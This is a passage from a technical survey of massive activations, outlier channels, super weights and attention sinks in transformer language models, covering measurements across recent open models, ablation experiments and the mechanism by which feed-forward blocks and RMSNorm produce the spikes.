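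RMSNorm may remove most of this variation before it reaches any block. If the two large values grow and shrink together, only the length of the vector changes, and RMSNorm discards the length. The equal 5.5% figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, by following the hidden state of the spike token on inputs from several tasks. Once the massive activation had appeared, the vector kept nearly the same length through the middle layers, and its direction was nearly the same for different inputs. A theory of what the blocks receive could therefore treat this vector as a constant, though a theory of the raw residual stream would need more care.

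The attention these tokens receive is much less regular. In LLaMA2-7B, An and colleagues found that it ranged from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens. Attention can vary even when a token's hidden state is nearly fixed, because the score also depends on the attending token's query.

### Open models of 2025 and 2026

Most of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, repeated the search on 24 newer models from eight families, including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They used 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, covering mathematics, code, web pages, reference works and several languages. To check whether a few odd texts caused the peaks, they scanned four of the models again on random subsets of the texts. With 1,000 texts, the peaks varied by about 10% at most.

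They report that 20 of the 24 models have massive activations. They count an activation as massive if its value is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median of the same token's hidden state, whereas Sun and colleagues use the median over all tokens. The difference could matter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the four models that failed the test. It reaches 7,968, but the median at that token is 13.9, so the ratio is only about 570. If the other tokens have smaller values, the model might pass Sun and colleagues' test.

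The other three models that fail are versions of Qwen3.5, with 0.8, 9 and 35 billion weights. Their largest listed values are 122, 956 and 132, and their ratios are all below 300. These are the clearest cases of current models without massive activations in the usual sense. There may be more. Chen and colleagues count Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B as passing, but the values in their table give ratios of about 59 and 740.

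Peak values vary widely between models, from about 100 to 1,000 in the Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. Within a family, the peak does not consistently rise with the number of weights. The listed peaks for Gemma 2 are 2,992 at 2 billion weights, 1,656 at 9 billion and 157,696 at 27 billion. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward weights for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. In Qwen3, for example, the peak is 1,512 in the 30-billion mixture-of-experts model and 35,328 in the ordinary 32-billion model.

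Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's largest activation depends on its family, architecture and stage of training, and their measurements show that it cannot be predicted from the number of weights alone. They compared finished models that differ in many ways at once, so they do not claim to know which difference is responsible. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, the largest activation jumps in the early layers and then stays high, as in LLaMA2, while in Gemma and Qwen3.5 it grows gradually with depth.

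A few dominant values also appear in networks other than transformers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports them in ResNet18, an image classifier, and in a simple feed-forward network with residual connections that recognises handwritten digits. Neither network has attention, so this kind of concentration does not require it. However, the study tracked the three largest activations instead of applying the thousandfold test, and the mechanism may differ from the one in language models. In networks without residual connections, large values still appeared in early layers but mostly did not persist into later ones.

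### Models that mix two kinds of attention

Several recent models use full attention, the kind described at the start, in only some of their layers. The other layers, such as linear-attention layers and the closely related state-space layers, use less compute by compressing the text so far into a summary of fixed size. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines where the large values sit in these hybrids.

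They had to change the method of measurement. In a standard transformer one can follow the token with the largest activation, but in a hybrid that token changes more often from layer to layer. They therefore chose, for each text, the token $t^\star$ that received the most attention from later tokens, averaged over all full-attention layers and heads. They then recorded its largest absolute value after every layer $\ell$:

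$$m^{(\ell)} = \max_j \big|X^{(\ell)}_{t^\star,\,j}\big|.$$

Massive activations correspond closely to attention sinks in LLaMA2-7B, but less closely in hybrid models.

The main experiments covered five kinds of linear attention, each at two model sizes, on 500 texts. When one layer in twelve used full attention, the sink token's value peaked in the layer just before full attention in at least 99.4% of cases. Picking a layer at random would succeed 9.1% of the time, but this baseline makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because ordinary tokens also peaked there in 41% to 94% of cases. The two kinds of token differ more clearly in the height of the peak, which was between 1.9 and 28 times the highest earlier value in the same block of layers for sink tokens and at most about 1.5 times for ordinary tokens.

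The values fell less between peaks when more of the layers used full attention. Su, Sun and colleagues divided the value in each intermediate layer by the lower of the two neighbouring peaks, capped the result at 100% and took the average. In the models with 1.3 billion weights, the average was 7% to 27% when one layer in twelve used full attention, 27% to 60% for one in six, and 78% to 93% for one in three. A standard transformer looks like the end of this sequence, since its values stay high through most of the middle layers.

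They also trained 24-layer models with a single full-attention layer at position 4, 12 or 20. The peak moved with that layer each time, although it was weak at position 4. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the placement of full attention determines where the peak forms. A participation ratio from one layer of a hybrid may therefore be a poor estimate of the ratio in the next layer.

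The results were more mixed for 12 publicly released hybrids with 1.2 to 397 billion weights. Between the peaks, the sink token had higher values than two comparison tokens in all 12 models. The gap was about twelvefold in one version of Qwen3.5 but smaller in Nvidia's Nemotron-H-56B, at 2.6-fold or more. In Nemotron-H-47B and Zamba2-2.7B, the peak stood out less at the sink token than at a comparison token. The Qwen3.5 models have the same layer-by-layer pattern as the others, but the sink token's values between the peaks average only 14 to 24, too low to count as massive. This fits the low maxima that Chen and colleagues found.

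### How large values distort similarity scores

Researchers often compare two hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

The score is a sum with one term per channel, so each channel's contribution can be calculated separately. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated these contributions for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet and found that one to five channels, out of hundreds, dominated the score.

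Suppose two unrelated tokens have 768 channels, of which 767 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Over those 767 channels, their cosine similarity will typically be within 0.04 of zero. If the last channel is 30 at both tokens, it adds 900 to the dot product and to each squared length, and the similarity rises to about $900/1{,}667 = 0.54$. The two tokens now look alike, although the last channel has the same value at every token and carries no information about either of them.

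A few outlier channels can account for most of a measurement taken over the whole vector, which matters for earlier claims that the hidden states of language models crowd into a narrow cone. Luo and colleagues attributed most of that crowding to the outlier channels, and found that the vectors distinguished word senses better with those channels set to zero. Timkey and van Schijndel instead subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so that every channel had an equal chance to affect the similarity score. This revealed similarities that did not show in the raw scores.

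### How they disable sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to split a hidden state into a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Some features, called dead features, never activate on any input. They receive no training signal of their own, so they tend to stay dead.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that large, steady channels can kill features before training begins. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average hidden state and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ the vector of the channels' standard deviations. A feature with weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ responds to the hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ with

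$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

and it can be active only if this is positive. The first term is the same for every token. If it is very negative, no token can make the sum positive.

At the start of training, $\mathbf{w}$ is a random vector of length one. Across features, the first term then has a standard deviation of $\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Across tokens, the second has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and its largest value in 100,000 tokens is about $C = 4.26$ times that. A feature is dead if the first term lies below the negative of this largest value. With $\gamma = \lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert/\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert$ and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability is

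$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma).$$

This gives a dead share of about 0.001% for $\gamma = 1$, 20% for $\gamma = 5$ and 39% for $\gamma = 15$, with a limit of 50%. Many autoencoders allow only the $k$ strongest of their $n$ features to be active at once. The features that align best with $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ are then active for every token, and the dead share can approach $1 - k/n$, which is 99.2% for 64 active features out of 8,192.

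The formula assumes that the second term is normally distributed, and it predicts too many deaths where rare large values keep some features from dying. Even so, over 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead features was 0.82 for the first cause of death and 0.89 for the second. In AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, subtracting the mean beforehand cut the initial share of dead features from 98% to under 5%. Training alone revives dead features slowly. On artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the features were still dead after two million steps.

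Language models are only mildly affected. Simon, Adams and Zou could train autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tried (versions of GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT). The severe cases were protein and image models. Puccetti and colleagues had found no outliers in an earlier protein model and suspected that its small vocabulary was the reason. The later results make that explanation doubtful, although the models and definitions differ.

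The harmful channels here are large at every token, unlike massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, extreme values at two tokens out of 4,096 would shift a channel's mean after normalisation by only about 0.03, compared with a typical channel size of around 1 at ordinary tokens. Massive activations of that kind would therefore not kill features in this way.

Subtracting the mean works because the large values are steady, but that steadiness also limits what observation can show. Recording activations shows how large a value is and how regularly it recurs, but not whether the model uses it. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the channels that dominated similarity scores were often not the ones that mattered most for the model's behaviour. Coupling between channels is even harder to observe, because a value that never changes cannot be correlated with anything, even if every other channel depends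 on it. Researchers have to change the value to see how the rest of the model responds.

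## Removal experiments: what breaks when a few components are deleted

The simplest way to test whether a model uses a component is to set it to zero and measure how much worse the model performs. Researchers call this ablation. It needs a control, usually zeroing the same number of ordinary components, because otherwise the damage might only mean that the whole network is fragile.

### Outlier channels in BERT

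Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, ran such a test on six BERT-family models. Each layer in these models ends with LayerNorm, a relative of RMSNorm that centres and rescales the hidden state, multiplies each channel by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. The researchers picked out the channels where both learned numbers were far from average in many layers, then set both to zero in every layer, making the channel zero in every layer's output. BERT-base has 12 layers and two such channels, so they changed 48 numbers, less than 0.0001% of the model's weights.

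When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed outlier channels in BERT-base, its average loss on masked words from WikiText rose from 2.30 to 4.53, or from a perplexity of about 10 to 93. Zeroing the same number in RoBERTa raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, or from a perplexity of about 7 to 2,600. The loss rose least in the smallest model, from 2.26 to 2.93. When they zeroed randomly chosen channels instead, the loss averaged 2.31 for BERT-base and 2.00 for RoBERTa over 1,000 draws.

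The two channels of BERT-base matter for different tasks. After fine-tuning (further training on one task), zeroing channel 308 lowered the score by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity but only 2.2 on a test of grammatical judgement. Zeroing channel 381 lowered these scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points respectively. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed both channels before fine-tuning, the finished models lost at most 2.9 points on any task, so fine-tuning can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the missing channels.

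Zeroing a channel removes both its average value and its variation, so these results don't show which of the two the model needs.

### Massive activations: zero versus mean

Sun and colleagues separated the two by running LLaMA2-7B normally up to layer 2, where its massive activations first appear, replacing those few values with fixed numbers, and letting the rest of the computation continue. They did the same in LLaMA2-13B at layer 4.

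| Massive activations | Perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are measured on WikiText. The accuracies are averages over five multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 40%, so the models with zeroed values do no better than chance. The infinite perplexity probably results from numerical overflow. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, measured a perplexity of 8,977 for the same model when they began each text with the usual start-of-text marker.

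As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of values close to the median, which had no effect on performance. This control is weaker than it looks because zeroing a median value, about 0.2, hardly changes the hidden state, whereas zeroing the largest activation changes it by more than 2,500.

Setting the values to their means is a better comparison. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141, so replacing it with its mean typically moves it hundreds of times further than the control moves a median value, yet the model predicts as well as before. Sun and colleagues calculated the means from 100 sequences in one text collection and tested the model on other collections, so the same constants work for different kinds of text.

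The model therefore needs the massive activations, but their exact values contain almost no information that it uses about the text. Sun and colleagues compare them to the bias $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about it. Two channels account for about 95% of the raw variance of the first token's hidden state across texts, by the earlier rough estimate. Setting these channels to their means removes that variance without harming predictions, so most of the variance in a hidden state can be irrelevant to the loss.

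Sun and colleagues' substitution changed the spikes' values but not their positions, which still carry information about the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the position of the second spike token depends on where the first full stop or line break falls.

### Single weights and a few rows

A super weight is an even smaller component to remove. Yu and colleagues compared removing the one in Llama-7B with removing the 7,000 largest other weights. The accuracies below are averages over seven tests.

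| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Without its super weight, the model assigns more probability to very common words. The probability of "the" roughly doubles, and that of a comma rises about tenfold. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned 81.4% to "cold". After the deletion, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

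The last row of the table tests whether the super weight matters only because it produces the massive activation. Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the activation's original value at the layer where it first appears, and report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. Two of the seven scores in that row match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which is surprising for a model with a perplexity of 721. Without those two tests, the recovery is about 31%. By either figure, most of the damage has some other cause. The super weight multiplies its input at every token, so it also affects the same channel at tokens without a massive activation.

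In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) deleted weights one step earlier in the same block. Each row of the gate and up matrices helps compute one entry of the expanded vector that enters the down-projection. Oh and colleagues fed the models a start-of-text marker, found the five largest entries of this vector in the early layer where massive activations arise, and zeroed the rows that compute them. These rows, which they call massive weights, contain about 41,000 numbers in Llama-3-8B, or 0.0005% of the model. They also tried the reverse, keeping those rows and zeroing all the others in both matrices. The table gives WikiText perplexities.

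| Model | Intact | Five massive rows zeroed | All other rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 105 | 10.15 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.68 | 11,136 | 3.47 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.41 | 1,786 | 2.47 |

In each model, zeroing five rows did far more harm than zeroing thousands of times as many weights around them. Oh and colleagues conclude that pre-training concentrates learning in the massive weights. This goes further than the evidence, because the models have between 32 and 126 layers, and the other layers may compensate for the loss of ordinary weights in one. The other rows also matter, since zeroing them reduced Llama-3-70B's average accuracy on five tests from 80.1% to 59.4%.

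### Single experts

In mixture-of-experts models, each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, looked for experts with extremely large outputs in the layers where massive activations form. They found three among the 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one among the 256 of Mixtral-8x7B, and ten among the 15,677 of DeepSeek-R1. Because they chose these "super experts" by the size of their outputs, the damage from removing them is a fair test of their importance.

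Removing the three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated its massive activations and raised its WikiText perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing random experts instead left perplexity at 8.71, averaged over five runs. Without the three experts, the model's average score on nine tests fell sharply, from 70.2% to 55.0%, but remained above chance.

In both DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo-7B, the damage depended heavily on the measure. When Su, Li and colleagues removed DeepSeek-R1's super experts, its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its average score on five tests of science, mathematics and programming fell from 75.6% to 1.8%. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

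Differences between the tests probably explain much of this gap. DeepSeek-R1 has to write long solutions, in which one error can spoil everything that follows, whereas OLMo-7B only has to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Aggregate laws for neural networks usually describe average loss, which rose only moderately for DeepSeek-R1, from 1.20 to 1.64 per token, even though the model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems.

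### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

When generating text, a language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them. On very long texts the cache fills up, and one remedy is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tried this with LLaMA2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

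They then replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was 5.60. This parallels setting massive activations to their mean. The model needs tokens at the start of the text to attend to, but their content hardly matters.

The harm varied between models. On a longer sample of books, removing the first four tokens raised the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B from 9.59 to 3,360 and that of MPT-7B from 15 to 460. The increase was much smaller for Pythia-12B, from 12 to 22, and for Falcon-7B, from 12 to 18.

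Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax. If the first token receives a share $a$ of a head's attention, deleting it multiplies every other attention weight by $1/(1-a)$, or by ten if the share is 90%. The later layers then receive a mixture of value vectors very different from the usual one.

Removing a massive activation has a similar effect through RMSNorm. In the example vector used earlier, zeroing both large entries makes the normalized values of the small ones about ninety times larger. In both cases the deleted component supplied most of a shared denominator, so deleting it rescales everything else.

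### Models that survive

Most of the dramatic results come from the Llama family and its close relatives. Owen and colleagues repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment on a wider range of models, with a start-of-text marker before each text. One of the 18 models, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations to remove. The WikiText perplexity results for the other 17 are below.

| Perplexity after zeroing massive activations | Models |
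|---|---|
| At most about 11% higher | GPT-2, Phi-2, Phi-4, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-2-11B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-12B |
| 10 to 25 times higher | Falcon-7B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B |
| Hundreds of times higher, or more | LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B, Gemma-7B |

Removing the values left perplexity at 10.99 in OPT-6.7B but raised it from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B. Setting them to their means instead left perplexity practically unchanged in all 17 models, so the finding that constants can replace the values generalises much better than the finding that the values are indispensable.

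Owen and colleagues could not identify what separates the fragile models from the robust ones. They noticed a weak tendency for zeroing to do more harm in models where the massive activations appear abruptly in the first layers, stay level and drop abruptly near the end. Gemma-7B is an exception, since its largest activations spike in the last layer.

Owen and colleagues zeroed massive activations once, at the layer where they first appeared. In a model such as Falcon-2-11B, where the values grow in several steps, later layers may build them up again. A small effect in this test could therefore mean either that the model doesn't need the activations or that it can replace them.

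Oh and colleagues also found that zeroing massive weights had almost no effect on accuracy in the Gemma-2 family, even when they removed both matrices in the chosen layer entirely. They suggest that the reason is the extra normalisation Gemma-2 applies to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Yet when Owen and colleagues zeroed activations instead of weights, the perplexity of Gemma-2-2B rose from 8 to 102. The two experiments deleted different things and measured the damage differently, so a model that is robust to one deletion may not be robust to another.

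### Does catastrophic damage imply strong coupling?

If deleting four numbers ruins a model, the rest of the model may be strongly coupled to them, which would violate the weak-coupling condition for simple laws. Whether the deletion shows strong coupling depends on how coupling is defined.

Let $L(x, a)$ be the loss on text $x$ when a component has the value $a$. Let $a(x)$ be the value it would normally have on that text, and $\bar{a}$ its mean. The two interventions of Sun and colleagues measure different quantities:

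$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, 0) - L(x, a(x))\big], \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, \bar{a}) - L(x, a(x))\big].$$

For the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B, $\Delta_{\text{zero}}$ is enormous and $\Delta_{\text{mean}}$ is about zero. Based on the reported standard deviations, zero is about 18 standard deviations from the normal value of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, and about 88 in LLaMA2-13B. Such a deviation is very unlikely to occur in the trained models without intervention. $\Delta_{\text{zero}}$ therefore measures the effect of pushing the models far outside their normal range, while $\Delta_{\text{mean}}$ measures how much variation within that range matters.

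Lindeberg's condition and Gabaix's formula concern variation, and a constant adds none. A constant also has zero covariance with every other part, so it is statistically uncoupled from them even if the model fails badly when it is removed.

The deletions are better evidence for coupling in the other sense, where changing one part changes the rest. A mean-field limit requires each part's effect to shrink as the system grows. The five rows that Oh and colleagues zeroed make up 0.0005% of Llama-3-8B and 0.00004% of Llama-3.1-405B, but zeroing them multiplied perplexity by 18 in the smaller model and by about 1,270 in the larger one. A theory can't treat these rows as five among many interchangeable parts, but it might still treat what they produce as a fixed background.

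Setting values to zero is also an extreme change, and the evidence about smaller changes is mixed. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that moderate increases slightly improved accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 weights they had ranked highest, and the accuracy of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64%. This suggests that ordinary training steps can do as much harm as deletion, but the random control was a single run. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it chose the weights by size or by activation spikes. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for a version of this model, so nearly all of the chosen weights must not be super weights in the original sense.

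The damage also depends on how much the other weights rely on a component, which training can change. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B while randomly switching off its massive weights, less often as training went on. Zeroing the top three rows afterwards reduced average accuracy from 76.4% to 72.7%, compared with a drop from 76.1% to 40.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit was much smaller with the other fine-tuning method they tried on this model, where accuracy after the deletion was 47.7%, compared with 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

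Deleting two components separately and then together tests more directly whether they interact. If they act independently, the separate losses should roughly add up to the joint loss. Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing BERT-base's two outlier channels separately lowered accuracy on a sentiment test by 0.6 and 3.4 points, while zeroing both lowered it by 20.8. On a paraphrase test, the separate losses were 10.5 and 4.6 points, and the joint loss was only 8.6. The channels seem to interact, but accuracy can show such patterns even without interaction, because a model's confidence can fall a lot before any of its answers change.

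The evidence that these components act as a constant background is strong for massive activations, because replacing their values with their means has little effect. It is weaker for super weights, because restoring the massive activation after deleting the super weight still left Llama-7B with a perplexity of 721. The idea is unproven for BERT's outlier channels, because zeroing them removed both their variation and their average.

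## Tracing the weights: how a few channels come to steer every layer

If massive activations act as a constant background, a model's weights must turn very different texts into nearly the same few values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how this happens, mainly in LLaMA2-7B. Other groups have found broadly the same process in more models, but disagree about what triggers the large values and where they start.

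### Rise, plateau and fall

LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Before block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, the first token's hidden state is about as large as any other. Block 4 then writes values in the thousands into two of its channels. The middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those channels, so the large values stay almost unchanged in the residual stream. Block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31, adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which brings the two channels back to the normal range.

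Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in other Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen3-8B, block 14 of 72 creates the spike, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel it. In Qwen2.5-14B, four blocks cancel the spike, including one attention block. Without cancellation, the final RMSNorm would shrink the other channels to almost nothing, and the model would predict nearly the same second word whatever the first word was.

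### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

The spike comes from the product inside the feed-forward block. Let $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ be the normalized input, $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ the $i$-th rows of the gate and up matrices, and $w_{ki}$ the down-projection weight that connects entry $i$ of the expanded vector to channel $k$. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. On 1,024 sentences of web text, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it changed the gate vector of LLaMA2-7B's spike tokens only slightly. If SiLU changes nothing at all, the output in channel $k$ is

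$$F_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^\top \mathbf{U}_k \tilde{\mathbf{h}}, \qquad \mathbf{U}_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathbf{g}_i\mathbf{u}_i^\top.$$

This is a quadratic form, so doubling the input quadruples the output. Only the symmetric part of the matrix, $\mathbf{S}_k = \tfrac12(\mathbf{U}_k + \mathbf{U}_k^\top)$, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $\mathbf{s}_j$ of length one with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, which gives

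$$F_k \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\,(\mathbf{s}_j\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2.$$

In LLaMA2-7B's spike channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so a single term dominates the sum. RMSNorm gives $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ the length $\sqrt{d}$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ and the dominant eigenvector $\mathbf{s}_\star$, their dot product is $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, and therefore

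$$F_k \approx \lambda_\star\, d\,\cos^2\theta.$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues print this last step as $\lambda_\star\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which does not follow from their previous line because that line squares the dot product. With 4,096 channels, a vector in a random direction has a squared cosine of about 1/4,096 on average, so its output averages about $\lambda_\star$. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024 times as much, whereas the printed formula would make the contrast only about 32-fold.

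The formula also connects the spike to super weights. Suppose one entry $i$ dominates the sum and its gate and up rows are parallel. The eigenvalue is then $w_{ki}\lVert\mathbf{g}_i\rVert\lVert\mathbf{u}_i\rVert$, and setting the single weight $w_{ki}$ to zero removes it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found something close to this in practice, with unusually large down-projection entries whose gate and up rows point in almost the same direction. Because the eigenvalue is a product of three numbers, a super weight need not be the largest weight in the model.

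The spike channels share nearly the same dominant eigenvector. A token that aligns with it therefore activates them all together, and the ratio between their values depends on the eigenvalues, not on the text. This would explain why the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B vary by the same 5.5%. A 2.7% change in the cosine between the token and the eigenvector is enough to produce a change of that size.

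### Why the first token triggers it

To find out which tokens align with this direction, Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in seven models' vocabularies at the start of a text. Between 98.4% and 99.9% became spike tokens there, but few did at later positions. In LLaMA2-7B, only 113 of 32,000 tokens did not spike. Most of the exceptions across the models were rare characters whose embeddings were still close to their random starting values, probably because training had seldom updated them.

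The first token can attend only to itself, so each head gives it a weight of exactly one. The attention block then reduces to a fixed linear map,

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1) = \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathbf{W}_O^\top\mathbf{W}_V^\top\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1,$$

where $\mathbf{W}_V$ and $\mathbf{W}_O$ are each head's value and output matrices. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this map turns the first token towards $\mathbf{s}_\star$. The formula explains why the rest of the text has no influence. It does not explain why one map should turn thousands of different embeddings in the same direction, which must be something that training built into the weights.

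Texts that repeat a single word provide a separate check. In the first attention block, every copy of the word has the same value vector, so averaging them gives that same vector whatever the attention weights. Each copy therefore receives the same attention output as the first token and should develop a spike too. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated tokens in LLaMA2 do acquire unusually long hidden states, like that of the first token. Setting a few feed-forward neurons (entries of the expanded vector) to zero shortens these hidden states considerably. One neuron in the first feed-forward block perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) also trace the first-token sink to a small part of the network spanning two blocks, and conclude that it depends only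 on the structure of causal attention, not on meaning.

Full stops and line breaks reach the same state in a different way. Their embeddings line up with the learned gain of RMSNorm, which makes their normalized vectors unusually long. Several early heads then attend mostly to the token itself, as they do at the start of a text. But this does not explain why only the first full stop or line break develops a spike in LLaMA2-7B, since later ones have the same embedding. Su, Sun and colleagues traced all eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through models with linear and full attention, and again found pronounced spikes only at the first word and the first full stop. A later full stop may attend to the earlier one instead of to itself, in which case it would no longer resemble a first token.

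### How RMSNorm makes spike tokens alike

Once a token has a spike, RMSNorm removes most of what distinguishes it from other spike tokens. In the earlier example vector, the two large entries become about 55 and −33 after RMSNorm, and the rest shrink to nearly zero. If two spike tokens have the same large values and unrelated small ones, their cosine similarity is about 0.9999. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that spike tokens pointed in varied directions before block 4 and had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

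A head computes its key from this vector. Since only two entries matter, the key of a spike token is approximately

$$\mathbf{k}_s \approx 55\,\mathbf{r}_a - 33\,\mathbf{r}_b,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_a$ and $\mathbf{r}_b$ are the rows of the head's key matrix for the two spike channels. The key is nearly the same for every text, apart from a rotation that Llama models use to encode position. Each head of LLaMA2-7B has 128 dimensions, but sink keys typically occupy only one or two of them. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens. The resulting difference in scores need not be enormous. If the sink's score is 10 higher than those of 1,000 other tokens, all equal, it receives 96% of the attention.

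Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this geometry with t-SNE, a method that flattens high-dimensional vectors into a picture and can distort distances. Gu and colleagues measured it more directly and found that the first token's keys are shorter than other tokens' keys but at a much smaller angle to the queries, so the sink results from the keys' direction rather than their length. The first token's value vectors are also short, so a head that attends mainly to that token adds little to the residual stream.

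*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* tested which channels the attention blocks rely on by masking some of the first token's channels at the input to those blocks in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. The unmasked model scored 86.7% on ARC-C, a four-option science test. Masking random channels lowered the score to 57.5%, and masking the channels with the largest values lowered it to 29.1%, close to guessing. Masking the 10% of channels with the largest RMSNorm gain did not lower the score, which was 87.5%. The attention blocks therefore rely on the channels that hold the large values, but not on many of the channels that RMSNorm amplifies most.

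Sinks can also form before any spike. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) found that many heads in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B already attended heavily to the start-of-text marker. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* shows a sink in Qwen3-4B in the attention block just before the feed-forward block that creates the spike. These early sinks must have another cause, and retraining with other designs can separate sinks from spikes altogether.

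### A single gating channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler trigger in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They gave LLaMA-3.2-1B random sequences of five tokens and recorded the input to the feed-forward block that creates the spike. In one example, channel 894 was 8.8 at the first token, while every other channel there was below 2 in magnitude. At the other four tokens, its value ranged from about −0.8 to 1.0.

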